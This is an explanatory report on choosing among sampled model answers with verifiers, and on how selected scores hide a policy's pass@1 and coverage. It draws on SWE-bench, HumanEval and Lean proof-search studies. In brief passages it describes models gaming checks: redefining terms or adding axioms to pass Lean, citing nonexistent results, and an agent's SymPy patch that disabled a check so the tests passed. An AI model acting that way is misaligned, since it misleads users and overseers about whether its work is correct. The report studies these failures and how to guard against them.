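# What selecting answers with a verifier hides about the model that produced them

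## Policies, samples, verifiers and the scores they produce

Best-of-n sampling gets better answers out of a language model without changing the model. A language model writes by drawing each word at random from probabilities it has computed, so two runs on the same question can produce different answers. Developers can use this variation by running the model n times on one task, scoring the n answers with an automatic check, and submitting only the one with the highest score. This raises measured accuracy, sometimes doubling it. Researchers were already using the method on short computer programs in 2021, and in 2026 it is a standard way to raise the scores of AI agents, which are models that use tools to work through a task in many steps.

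In *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (January 2026), Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B, a mid-sized open-weight model from Alibaba, sixteen times on each problem in SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, each with tests that a correct fix must pass. Each run produced a patch (a set of edits to the code), but only one patch per problem could count. A patch chosen at random solved the problem 22.6% of the time. When automatic checks chose the patch without access to the benchmark's own tests, the figure rose to between 33.2% and 40.6%, depending on the check. A perfect picker would have reached only 51.4%, because all sixteen patches were wrong on the remaining problems.

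Those scores are no longer high. By July 2026, *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (Kwok, Li and colleagues, 2026) had reported 78.2% on the same benchmark, also with selection. The spread among the earlier scores is more interesting, because all seven came from one model and one fixed set of 8,000 patches.

### Policies, candidates and verifiers

Here *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning, means the model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a given task, before anyone selects among them. The distribution depends on the model's weights, the prompt, the tools, the limit on steps and the sampling temperature (a setting that controls how varied the draws are). Raghavendra and colleagues held the temperature at 1.0 and allowed Qwen3-32B at most 30 turns per attempt. In an early OpenAI study, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) got the best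 single-answer results from one small code model at a temperature of 0.2, and the best results from a hundred tries at 0.8. Comparing a single-answer score taken at the low setting with a best-of-100 score taken at the high one therefore means comparing two policies, even though the weights are identical.

A *candidate* is one answer, or one complete agent run, sampled from the policy. In the SWE-bench case each patch is a candidate.

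A *verifier* is anything that scores, accepts or rejects candidates. Four kinds are common. Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the rules. A reward model is a neural network trained on examples of known quality to score answers. A model judge is an ordinary language model prompted to grade answers.

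A judge model's grade comes from a probability distribution over possible grades. The judge usually outputs a single whole number, and Kwok and colleagues found that this left 27% of comparisons tied on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. They instead averaged all the possible grades, weighting each by the probability the judge gave it. A run that is equally likely to get a 14 or a 15 then scores 14.5, so it no longer ties with a run that is certain to get a 14.

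*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) makes the most important distinction among these, between what it calls oracles and imperfect verifiers. A proof checker is an oracle, meaning that any proof it accepts is correct. Unit tests and model judges are imperfect because they can accept wrong answers.

Verifiers also differ in what they score. An *outcome verifier* scores only the final answer, while a *process verifier*, or process reward model, scores each step of a solution. Suppose a candidate simplifies 16/64 by striking out the two sixes and gets 1/4. An outcome verifier with the answer key accepts it because 1/4 is correct, but a good process verifier gives the striking-out step a low score.

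### Rules for picking one candidate

In *best-of-n*, the developer draws n candidates and submits the one with the highest verifier score. This method produced the best result in the SWE-bench case. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a stronger model from Anthropic, explored each software project and wrote a weighted checklist for a good fix. GPT-5 then scored every patch against the checklist, and the patch with the highest total was submitted.

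*Reranking* is the broader term for sorting candidates by any score and taking the top one. The score can come from the policy itself. Chen and colleagues sampled 100 programs for each of 164 short Python tasks and submitted the one whose tokens had the highest average log-probability under the model. This solved 44.5% of the tasks, compared with 37.7% for a single sample and 77.5% for picking a program that passed the tests. Ranking by the sum of the log-probabilities instead, which favours short programs, could do slightly worse than picking at random, so whether reranking helps depends on the score.

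In *rejection sampling*, the developer draws candidates one at a time and submits the first whose score clears a threshold, so n isn't fixed. A coding agent does this when it keeps rewriting a function from scratch until the tests pass. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, point out two practical drawbacks: the amount of compute needed is known only on average, and the draws are hard to run in parallel.

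*Majority voting* selects an answer without checking its content. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced it for reasoning problems. The method samples many solutions, ignores their reasoning and returns the most frequent final answer. If seven of sixteen solutions end in 12, five in 15 and the rest are scattered, the submission is 12. This works when the policy's most common answer is right, and otherwise becomes more certain to fail as the number of samples grows, as Bay and Yearick (2026) show in *When More Sampling Hurts*. Software patches almost never match word for word, so Raghavendra and colleagues instead chose the patch whose text was most similar to the other fifteen.

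AI companies have used the same methods on their own models. Anthropic's *Claude’s extended thinking* (2025) describes sampling many independent lines of reasoning, then choosing among them by vote, a second model's check or a learned scoring function.

### Four scores from one set of candidates

*Pass@1* is the chance that a single candidate is correct, averaged over tasks. It is the policy's score without selection, and can be estimated by picking blindly from a pool of candidates. *Coverage*, or pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k candidates is correct, which is also the accuracy of a perfect verifier choosing among them. *Selected accuracy* is the accuracy of the candidates the actual verifier picks. For Qwen3-32B with the checklist verifier, pass@1 is 22.6%, coverage is 51.4% and selected accuracy is 40.6%.

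It would be natural to judge the verifier by how often it finds a correct candidate when there is one to find. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, splits success in just this way, into the probability that a correct candidate exists times the probability that the verifier picks it. The checklist does so in 40.6/51.4 of the cases, or 79%. That sounds impressive until one runs the same sum for the blind pick, which gets 44%, because many pools contain several correct patches. A fairer measure subtracts what luck would have given anyway:

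headroom recovered = (selected accuracy − pass@1) / (coverage − pass@1)

with all three measured on the same candidates. For the checklist that is 18.0 points out of a possible 28.8, or 62.5%. The percentages of problems solved below come from Raghavendra and colleagues; the last column follows from them by this formula.

| What picked the patch | Problems solved | Headroom recovered |
|---|---|---|
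| Blind pick | 22.6% | 0% |
| Similarity to the other fifteen patches | 33.2% | 37% |
| Tests written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Similarity to a patch by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 35.0% | 43% |
| GPT-5 as judge | 37.1% | 50% |
| Checklist by Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked by GPT-5 | 40.6% | 62.5% |
| Perfect verifier | 51.4% | 100% |

Most rows of that table include work by models much stronger than Qwen3-32B, which affects the result. In another test, on a coding variant of the model with a blind-pick score of 39.6%, selected accuracy rose to about 54% with checklists by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 43% with checklists by Qwen3-32B. The candidates came from the same policy in both arms, so the difference of about 11 points came from the checklists.

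Selection can change the result only on a *mixed pool*, a task whose candidates include both correct and incorrect ones. If all sixteen candidates are wrong, as they were on 243 of the 500 problems, or all sixteen are right, the choice of verifier doesn't affect whether the submitted patch is correct. For this reason, *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports its verifier's accuracy only on mixed pools. If a benchmark has no mixed pools, coverage equals pass@1 and headroom recovered is undefined. Headroom recovered is negative when a verifier picks worse than chance.

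Other papers use related measures, and some of the names have more than one meaning. Zhang and Li (2027), in *Predicting Inference-Time Scaling Gains from Labeled Validation-Set Output Statistics*, list several ways to express a single gain. By their definitions, the checklist result is a gain of 18.0 points, a ratio of 1.8, or 23% of the distance to a perfect score. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) defines "conversion efficiency" in the same way as headroom recovered, except that it starts from majority voting, so the figure is lower wherever voting already helps. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025), "generation-verification gap" means coverage minus selected accuracy. This report uses the phrase in its other sense, which is how much a model's answers improve when someone filters or reweights them using that model's own checking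 or another model's.

### Coverage on one task and over a benchmark

Take one task on which the policy succeeds with probability p, and draw n candidates independently, so that no attempt profits from an earlier one. Each candidate is wrong with probability 1 − p. All n are wrong with probability (1 − p)^n, since the probabilities of independent events multiply. At least one is correct in every other case, so

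coverage on one task = 1 − (1 − p)^n.

The chance that every draw fails shrinks exponentially as the number of draws grows. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found this pattern for individual problems in recorded attempts at 128 competition mathematics problems.

In practice nobody knows p, and estimating coverage from a finite number of candidates requires a small correction. Suppose four of sixteen recorded candidates are correct and we want coverage at k = 4. Putting the observed rate of 4/16 into the formula gives 68%. Chen and colleagues showed that this shortcut is biased, and counted subsets instead. Of the 1,820 ways to choose four candidates from the sixteen, 495 contain no correct one, so their method gives 1 − 495/1,820, or 73%. This method is now the usual one.

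A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, so the formula must be applied to each task before averaging. Chen and colleagues print three of their Python tasks, on which a single sample from their model passed with probability 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005. With sixteen samples, coverage on these tasks is practically 100%, 95% and 8%, which averages 68%. Applying the formula to the mean success rate, 36%, would instead give 99.9%. Using the mean always overestimates coverage when tasks differ in difficulty. Bay and Yearick derive this from Jensen's inequality. The failure probability (1 − p)^n is a convex function of p, and the average of a convex function is never smaller than the function of the average. The overestimate can be large on real data. Iyengar reanalysed an older set of samples from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, whose mean success rate on 128 mathematics problems was 27%. If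 the problems had been equally difficult, coverage after ten tries would have been 96%, but the measured rates give 61% because the model almost never solved 44 of them.

Selecting answers with a verifier can almost erase the difference between two policies' scores. Suppose one policy succeeds 25% of the time on every task and another succeeds 50% of the time. Their pass@1 differs by a factor of two, but with n = 16 and a perfect verifier, the first reaches 1 − 0.75^16, or 99.0%, and the second 1 − 0.5^16, or 99.998%. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, the weaker policy would miss about five and the stronger one none, and a few errors in the answer key could hide that gap. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) traced a model's failure to reach full coverage on a set of 128 school mathematics problems to one such error, a wrongly labelled answer.

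Two policies can both have a pass@1 of 50% if one solves every task half the time and the other always solves half of the tasks and never the rest. Best-of-16 with a perfect verifier raises the first policy's score to almost 100% but leaves the second's at exactly 50%, because the second policy's 16 samples for any task are either all correct or all wrong.

| n | 25% on every task | 50% on every task | Half the tasks always, half never |
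|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 43.8% | 75.0% | 50.0% |
| 4 | 68.4% | 93.8% | 50.0% |
| 8 | 90.0% | 99.6% | 50.0% |
| 16 | 99.0% | 99.998% | 50.0% |

At n = 1 the policy in the right column is twice as accurate as the one in the left, but from n = 3 onward it scores lower. Which model is better depends on whether the user gets one answer or the pick of several, and on whether there is a reliable way to pick. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026), on reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards, recommends reporting the whole curve from one sample to 256, because further training can raise pass@1 while lowering coverage at large sample counts.

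### Right and wrong acceptances

All of this assumed a verifier that makes no mistakes. A real one can reject a correct candidate (a *false negative*) or accept a wrong one (a *false positive*). A correct candidate that it accepts is a *true positive*. With rejection sampling, false negatives mostly slow the search, since the developer can draw another candidate, but a false positive ends the search with a wrong answer.

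The damage from false positives depends on the policy as well as the verifier. If a verifier accepts 90% of correct candidates and 5% of wrong ones, and is given 1,000 candidates on a task where p is 0.2, it accepts 180 of the 200 correct candidates and 40 of the 800 wrong ones. An accepted answer is therefore right in 180 cases out of 220, or 82%. On a harder task, with p at 0.02, the same verifier accepts 18 of 20 correct candidates and 49 of 980 wrong ones, so an accepted answer is right in 18 cases out of 67, or 27%. The verifier's error rates are the same on both tasks, but the harder task has more wrong candidates and fewer correct ones.

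In general, if T is the share of correct candidates that the verifier accepts and F the share of wrong ones, Bayes' rule gives

accuracy of accepted answers = T·p / (T·p + F·(1 − p)).

Dorner and colleagues use this fraction as the accuracy of rejection sampling. Its denominator also determines how many candidates the developer must draw, since the verifier accepts one in every 1/(T·p + F·(1 − p)) on average. That is about 4.5 draws on the easier task above and 15 on the harder one, where the accepted answer is probably wrong. This calculation assumes that T and F are the same on both tasks, but they may differ. Stroebl and colleagues found that incorrect programs from weaker models pass limited tests more often than those from stronger models.

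T and F also depend partly on a choice, because most verifiers return a score and someone has to set the threshold for acceptance. Lowering the threshold accepts more correct candidates and more wrong ones. A verifier's *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic") plots T against F as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. Dorner and colleagues proved that, for a given task, the accuracy of both best-of-n and rejection sampling depends only on p and this curve, whose strict end determines where accuracy settles as n grows.

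### What a selected score leaves open

Suppose a reader knows only that Qwen3-32B scored 40.6% with best-of-16. Coverage must be at least 40.6%, because the verifier can only select a correct answer if one of the sixteen candidates is correct. Pass@1 must be at least a sixteenth of the score, about 2.5%, which is its value if 40.6% of the problems have one correct patch each and the rest have none. If the verifier does no worse than picking at random, pass@1 is at most 40.6%. The true value, 22.6%, is well inside that range, but so are the values of some very different models. A reader cannot tell from the score alone whether the policy solves a few problems reliably or many of them rarely, or how much of the result is due to GPT-5 and Claude.

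The remaining questions are which facts about a policy we can infer from a selected score, and whether the gain from selection ever leads to *policy improvement*, a change in the model that makes its candidates better even before selection.

Researchers interpret the gain in three ways. Brown and colleagues argue that on tasks with automatic checks, higher coverage translates directly into more problems solved, so sampling plus a verifier is a real gain in capability. Stroebl and colleagues argue that verifiers accept wrong answers, which limits the true gain and inflates the apparent one. Kwok and colleagues want to build better verifiers because, in their view, selection only brings out what the policy already does some of the time.

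## The case that sampling plus a verifier is a real gain in capability

People who hold this view judge capability by what the user receives. Someone who asks for a bug fix gets one patch, and best-of-16 with the checklist verifier almost doubled the chance that a patch from Qwen3-32B would work. The user has no reason to care that the weights stayed the same or that fifteen other patches were discarded. On this view, capability belongs to the whole system, which a developer can improve by training the model further or by using the same compute to sample and check more candidates.

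Defenders of the view also have a good argument against scoring the model without the verifier. A model's prompt, tools and settings always affect its score, and nobody subtracts what they contribute. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) treats changing a model's input and choosing among several sampled outputs as two ways to change the distribution of answers. If either works, the user gets better answers than the model's raw samples.

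### A verifier in place of a larger model

The first quantitative evidence for this argument came from *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021), in which OpenAI researchers tried to get GPT-3 to solve school math problems that take two to eight steps of arithmetic. With ordinary fine-tuning, scores improved only slowly as model size increased. Extrapolating the trend, the researchers estimated that a model would need 10^16 parameters to score 80%, about 57,000 times as many as the largest GPT-3.

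So the researchers trained a verifier. They first fine-tuned a generator model on about 7,500 problems with worked solutions. The generator then wrote 100 solutions to each problem, and the researchers labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone. They trained a second model, the verifier, to predict these labels. For each new problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system chose the one the verifier scored highest (best-of-n with n = 100).

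A 6-billion-parameter generator with a verifier of the same size did slightly better than a fine-tuned 175-billion-parameter model that answered each question once. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that the verifier helped about as much as a 30-fold increase in model size. The smaller system takes less computation to train but more to answer each question. If computation per token is proportional to model size, writing and scoring 100 solutions takes roughly seven times as much computation as one answer from the large model. The verifier also helped only when it was trained on many problems.

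In 2024 Brown and colleagues made the same comparison in dollars, running three models that are now long out of date on SWE-bench Lite, a 300-problem subset of SWE-bench. Five attempts per problem with the cheap DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.6% of the problems for $10.80 in total. One attempt per problem solved 24.0% with GPT-4o, for $39, and 26.7% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for $51. But the benchmark's own tests picked the winning patch from the five, so the 29.6% is coverage. A developer facing a new bug would probably get less, because nobody has written the tests for it yet.

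*Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) compares models even further apart in size. It reports that a policy with 1 billion parameters, guided by a process verifier, can beat one with 405 billion on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. The 1 billion figure excludes the verifier's own parameters.

### From a hundred samples to ten thousand

If a hundred samples can stand in for a larger model, more samples might stand in for a much larger one. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 candidates per problem to find out. On competitive programming problems, coverage for Gemma-2B, a very small model, rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000. On SWE-bench Lite, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct went from 15.9% to 56% with 250 samples, at a time when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. For most models and tasks the curve roughly followed

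coverage ≈ exp(a·n^b),

where a and b are negative numbers fitted to the data, so coverage keeps creeping towards 100%.

Models from the same family gave coverage curves of the same shape, shifted sideways when n is on a logarithmic scale. Going from 20% to 40% coverage, for example, therefore takes about the same multiple of samples for a small model as for a larger one in its family. The small model can also match the larger one's coverage by taking a roughly fixed multiple of its samples, so extra samples can substitute for a better model, as the view requires. This doesn't always work, since none of the eight models in the Pythia family solved any of the programming problems, even after 10,000 tries.

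Coverage helps the user only if something can find the correct candidate. Without an answer key, competition problems with numerical answers have no automatic checker, so Brown and colleagues tried selecting answers by majority vote, by a reward model, and by a vote weighted by the reward model's scores. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage for Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9% to 98.4%, but the accuracy of the selector that improved most rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. All three selectors had levelled off by about 100 samples. In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues found that selected accuracy rose until about 400 samples and then fell. They attributed the fall to wrong solutions that the verifier rated highly, a weakness common in learned reward models.

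A defender of the view can read these numbers as room for improvement. At n = 10,000 the pool nearly always contained a correct answer, so a better verifier could have gained up to 57 points. Brown and colleagues also read 105 solutions in which the same model had reached the listed answer to an easier school problem. Over 90% of them had sound reasoning, which suggests that the correct answers were mostly not lucky guesses and that a better verifier could have selected them by their reasoning.

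### Spending samples where they help

Even with a mediocre verifier, a developer can get more from a fixed amount of compute by matching the method to the problem. Snell and colleagues sorted 500 competition problems into five levels of difficulty, based on how often their model, a version of Google's PaLM 2, solved each one in 2,048 tries. They then compared a form of best-of-n with beam search. In beam search, the model writes several possible first steps, a process verifier scores them, and the system keeps the best few. The model then writes several possible next steps for each of those, and the process repeats until the solutions are complete.

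On the two easiest of the five difficulty levels, beam search got worse as its budget grew, apparently because it favored steps that the verifier scored too highly. On the next two levels it beat best-of-n. No method made much progress on the hardest level. Choosing the better method for each level gave about the accuracy of best-of-64 with only 16 samples. That count excludes the 2,048 samples per problem that Snell and colleagues used to measure difficulty, so a real system would need a way to tell hard problems from easy ones with less compute.

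They also compared the small model, given extra computation on each question, with a model about 14 times larger that answered once, keeping total computation equal. Training happens once, but the extra computation is needed for every question, so the result depended on how heavily people would use the model. With light use, the small model often did better. With heavy use, it still did better on easy questions but worse on hard ones. Computation at answering time can therefore replace training computation, but more of it is needed as problems get harder.

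Later results on stronger models also depend on circumstances. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (Agarwal, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) tested eight open models with 7 to 235 billion parameters and found that no strategy was always best. For each type of model, though, the best available result kept improving as test-time compute increased.

### Learning from scores and learning by imitation

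These measurements were all made at particular budgets. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute Without Verification or RL is Suboptimal*, Setlur, Rajaraman and colleagues (2025) set out to prove what happens as budgets grow. They compared two ways of teaching a model to use a budget of H tokens per problem. A verifier-free method trains the model to imitate m correct solutions by an expert. A verifier-based method trains it on m of its own attempts, each with a score, and uses no expert solutions. An attempt's score is the number of tokens left in the budget when it reaches the right answer, so an attempt that gets there at token 200 out of 1,000 scores about 800, and one that never does scores zero.

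In the worst case, imitation falls short of the best expert by at least an amount proportional to H/√m, while the verifier-based method falls short by at most an amount proportional to H/m. If the training data grow in step with the budget, so that m = H, the first bound becomes proportional to √H and the second becomes constant, so the gap between the methods grows like √H. With H = 10,000, the gap is on the order of 100 points out of a possible 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms, so the theorem doesn't imply any particular rise in accuracy.

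The proof assumes that the model's solutions to a given problem vary a lot in how many tokens they need. This variation hurts imitation, because the model is trained to copy long detours along with short routes, with no signal about which is better. The proof also assumes a fixed chance that an attempt scores well above the model's average on that problem, which Setlur and colleagues call anti-concentration. This condition matters because scores can't reveal good attempts that the model never makes. Finally, the training data must grow at least as fast as the token budget.

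The theorem supports best-of-n less than it appears to, because both methods it compares retrain the model, while best-of-n leaves the model unchanged. Setlur and colleagues tested selection only in their larger experiments, where they used best-of-n because reinforcement learning with long token budgets took too much compute. They gave Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters between 512 and 8,192 tokens per competition problem. Best-of-n with a trained verifier used tokens eight times as efficiently as a model trained to imitate strings of failed attempts ending in a success. As the theory predicts, imitation scored 2.1 points higher on problems where the solutions varied least, and best-of-n scored 4.7 points higher where they varied most.

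### Proof checkers

The view is strongest when the verifier can't accept a wrong answer. Every accepted answer is then right, even if the policy rarely succeeds. If the verifier also accepts every correct candidate, selected accuracy equals coverage. Drawing more samples then can't lower the score, so the decline that Cobbe and colleagues saw after 400 samples can't happen.

Proof checkers come close to this ideal. In Lean, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. A model could still try to get around this check, for instance by redefining a term so that the theorem becomes trivial, or by adding the conclusion as an axiom. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026), a benchmark of 68 open conjectures, mostly from the mathematician Paul Erdős, guards against this with a second program. It compares the theorem and its definitions with a trusted copy, allows only Lean's three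 standard axioms, and runs the whole proof through the kernel again.

*Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) reports a large-scale test of search against Lean at Google DeepMind. The system, AlphaProof Nexus, attempted 353 Lean statements of open Erdős problems, with up to 3,000 episodes for each. In each episode, Gemini 3.1 Pro works on a partial proof over several turns and uses Lean's error messages to correct it. The system proved 9 of the 353, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If the other 344 searches ran to the limit, about a million episodes failed, and Lean accepted none of them. Some of these failures would have been hard to catch by eye. In the highest-ranked failed attempts, the model often hid the whole difficulty inside one unproved lemma or relied on "established" results that turned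 out not to exist.

These episodes are not independent samples, because later ones build on partial proofs from earlier ones. A simpler version, whose searchers never shared their work, is closer to plain repeated sampling. It also solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest.

Adamczewski and Bloom measured what repetition adds with a newer model. Given one attempt and $300 per conjecture, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68, and four other models solved none. With repeated attempts, some on larger budgets, it solved 5, including a question from 1931 about sets of numbers whose subsets all have different sums. It solved two of the five in only one of three attempts each, so a single attempt would probably have missed them. All this cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the single-attempt run. On 56 of the 63 conjectures still open, 172 completed attempts produced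 nothing. Mathematicians nevertheless have five answers they didn't have before, which is the kind of gain the view describes.

One long attempt can be a better use of money than repeated attempts. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) let a model work on a single long attempt with constant feedback from Lean. On five open Erdős problems, this succeeded 82.5% of the time for an average of $138, failures included, while three separate attempts needed $202 to do as well. At larger budgets, repetition reached higher success rates. The quality of the policy matters too. *OEIS Open* (2026) compares systems on 492 conjectures about integer sequences. AlphaProof Nexus had proved 9% of them, while three newer general-purpose models, each running once at a similar cost, resolved between 22% and 30%.

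Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to check that the statement matches the intended problem. Moalla and colleagues got a short disproof of the Poincaré conjecture, which has been proved, because the Lean version omitted a hypothesis. Tsoukalas and colleagues had experts check every solved statement against the original problem. Even so, Adamczewski and Bloom later counted the nine statements as parts or variants of seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved.

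### Tasks without a proof checker

The obvious objection is that very few tasks have a proof checker. Lean can't check a legal brief or a medical diagnosis. Even in mathematics, someone first has to express the problem in terms that Lean's library already contains. Elsewhere developers rely on unit tests, reward models and model judges. For those, the plateau at about 100 samples is a better guide to the gains from sampling than the Erdős problems are.

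One reply is that people keep finding ways to make new tasks checkable. Brown and colleagues suggested in 2024 that developers could translate informal mathematics into Lean, and *LeanMarathon* (2026) describes a system that did so for all seven target theorems in two research papers. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (2026), Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues at Amazon Web Services translated programs written in Rust, an ordinary programming language, into Lean, along with statements of what each program should do. Their system proved 1,054 of a sample of 2,000 such statements, with a limit of 30 minutes each. A proof can cover all of a program's possible inputs, unlike unit tests, which try only a few.

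For other tasks, defenders of this view reply that developers can use compute to build better verifiers. Cobbe and colleagues found that extra training data helped their verifiers more than it helped ordinary fine-tuning. More recent examples are the stronger checklists of Raghavendra and colleagues and the averaged grades of Kwok and colleagues. Defenders don't mind that a stronger model often does the checking, since the user is paying for the whole system. But they assume that verifiers will improve faster than drawing more samples exposes their remaining mistakes. The successes with Lean can't settle whether that is true, because a proof checker doesn't make such mistakes.

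## The case that verifier errors cap and inflate the gain

Unit tests make such mistakes. Stroebl and colleagues argue that these mistakes limit what sampling can achieve, however many candidates are sampled, because extra candidates don't make the tests better at separating correct programs from incorrect ones.

### A limit that no budget removes

Suppose a policy writes a correct program for a task 20% of the time, and the tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Then 20% of draws are correct and accepted, and another 20% (a quarter of 80%) are wrong and accepted. Under rejection sampling, an accepted program is therefore correct half the time, no matter how many draws came before it, because the draws are independent and the tests stay the same.

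More draws make it more likely that some program passes. As that chance approaches 100%, the chance of submitting a correct program rises toward 50% but never exceeds it.

| n | Some candidate passes the tests | The submitted program is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 20% |
| 2 | 64% | 32% |
| 5 | 92% | 46% |
| 10 | 99% | 50% |
| 100 | 100% | 50% |

Over a whole benchmark, the model's limit is its accuracy among accepted answers, averaged over the tasks. A stronger model may do better than that with a single answer. If

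pass@1 of the strong model > accuracy of the weak model's accepted answers,

then the weak model can't catch up at any n. On the task above, a model that is right 60% of the time beats the weak one whether the weak one gets ten tries or a million. With a proof checker the right-hand side is 100%, so the inequality never holds and the results with Lean are unaffected. With any other verifier, the developer can raise the limit only by improving the policy or the verifier.

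### Weak and strong models under the same tests

Stroebl and colleagues looked for real cases of this inequality in two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval (the 164 tasks from Chen and colleagues) and MBPP. The extended versions, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, have many more tests per task. They used the original tests as the verifier and the extended tests to determine whether a program was actually correct. The models ranged from CodeGen and Vicuna 7B to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, all from 2024 or earlier. Each model wrote at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

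Models with a lower pass@1 had a larger share of wrong programs among those that passed the original tests. The relationship was nearly linear and held across model families. For several of the weaker models, accuracy with unlimited sampling would still have been below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single answer.

A typical false positive came from CodeGen-6B on a task that asks for the positive numbers in a list. Its program also rounded each number down to an integer. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed.

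Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, more than a tenth of the accepted programs were wrong. The difference between weak and strong models was larger on these tasks. Some of the errors are debatable. One HumanEval task doesn't specify how to handle an empty list, yet a program that raises an error on one counts as wrong.

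False positives, the wrong programs that passed the original tests, were also worse code in other ways. In a separate run, the models had to follow rules about naming, line and function length, or comments. False positives broke these rules more often than correct programs did, for every model and every rule. Breaking the rules reflects a failure to follow formatting instructions as much as poor quality, but the result suggests that a user who receives a hidden bug also receives code that makes it harder to find.

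### The cost of another sample

A wrong program that passes its tests can do more harm than no program. To account for this, Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct submission a reward of 1 and each wrong one a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8. If nothing passed, the reward was zero. They then replayed 200 recorded candidates per task in 1,000 random orders and found the n with the highest average reward, without subtracting anything for compute.

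The best n was often below 10. With a penalty of 4, it was 5 or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was high enough, the best n was 0, meaning the model should not attempt the tasks.

This is surprising at first, since on any one task every draw has the same odds. The explanation is that tasks differ in difficulty. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate it with a simplified model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In this model, 58% of tasks are easy, with an 87% chance of a correct program per draw, and 42% are hard, with a 13% chance. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. If the first program fails, the task is probably a hard one, because most easy tasks are already finished. The odds for each attempt, given that all earlier ones failed, follow from these numbers:

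| Attempt | Task is hard | Attempt is correct and passes | Attempt is wrong and passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42% | 56% | 11% |
| 2 | 83% | 26% | 19% |
| 3 | 97% | 15% | 21% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 13% | 22% |

From the third attempt on, a program that passes is more likely to be wrong than right. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the developer should stop after two attempts. If the harm is twice the good, the developer should make only one attempt, and if it is more than about five times the good, none at all.

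The conclusion depends on being able to submit nothing. In the simplified model, a single attempt, submitted only if it passes the tests, gives a correct program on 56% of tasks, a wrong one on 11% and nothing on 33%. Unlimited attempts give a correct program on 72% and a wrong one on 28%, which adds 16 points of correct answers and 17 points of wrong ones. The extra attempts can only raise the score on a benchmark, where a blank counts the same as an error, but they may be a net loss for a company that would have to find the bugs later. Stroebl and colleagues don't estimate how large the penalty for a wrong answer is in practice. They also couldn't identify why false positives rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, whose best number of attempts at low penalties was much higher.

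Researchers had seen something similar in older software that repaired programs by searching through possible edits. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes Long and Rinard's study of two such systems. Wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude, and when a system stopped at an early passing patch, widening the search made it find fewer correct repairs.

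### The same tests for choosing and grading

Stroebl and colleagues could see the false positives only because they had a second, stricter set of tests. If they had used the original tests both to select programs and to grade them, every accepted program would have counted as correct. A developer with only the original tests would see just the middle column of the first table above. Those tests overstate the true accuracy by 20 points at n = 1 and by almost 50 at n = 10. The tests are equally weak in both cases, but drawing more samples gives more chances for a wrong program to pass.

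Verifier errors could have inflated one of the results that supports the previous view, the rise to 56% that Brown and colleagues measured on SWE-bench Lite. A problem counted as solved if any of its 250 sampled patches passed the benchmark's tests, even if that patch was wrong. How much of the rise is real therefore depends on how often those tests accept wrong patches.

### Wrong patches that pass

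Researchers have since found that patches from agents from 2024 onwards often pass the tests despite being wrong. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the project's developers changed along with their own fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on 877 passing patches from three agents and found that 7.8% failed. They then had a language model write new tests to find inputs on which a patch and the developers' fix behave differently, and found such inputs for 29.6% of the patches. They examined 77 of these patches by hand and found that 22 were certainly wrong and 4 were right, but they couldn't settle the other 51. Overall, they estimate that 11% of passing patches were wrong.

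One wrong patch was for a bug in SymPy, a mathematics library. In one mode, SymPy rejected ordinary points because it wrongly treated their coordinates as imaginary. The developers corrected the check, but the agent's patch turned it off in that mode, so the library would also accept points that had imaginary coordinates.

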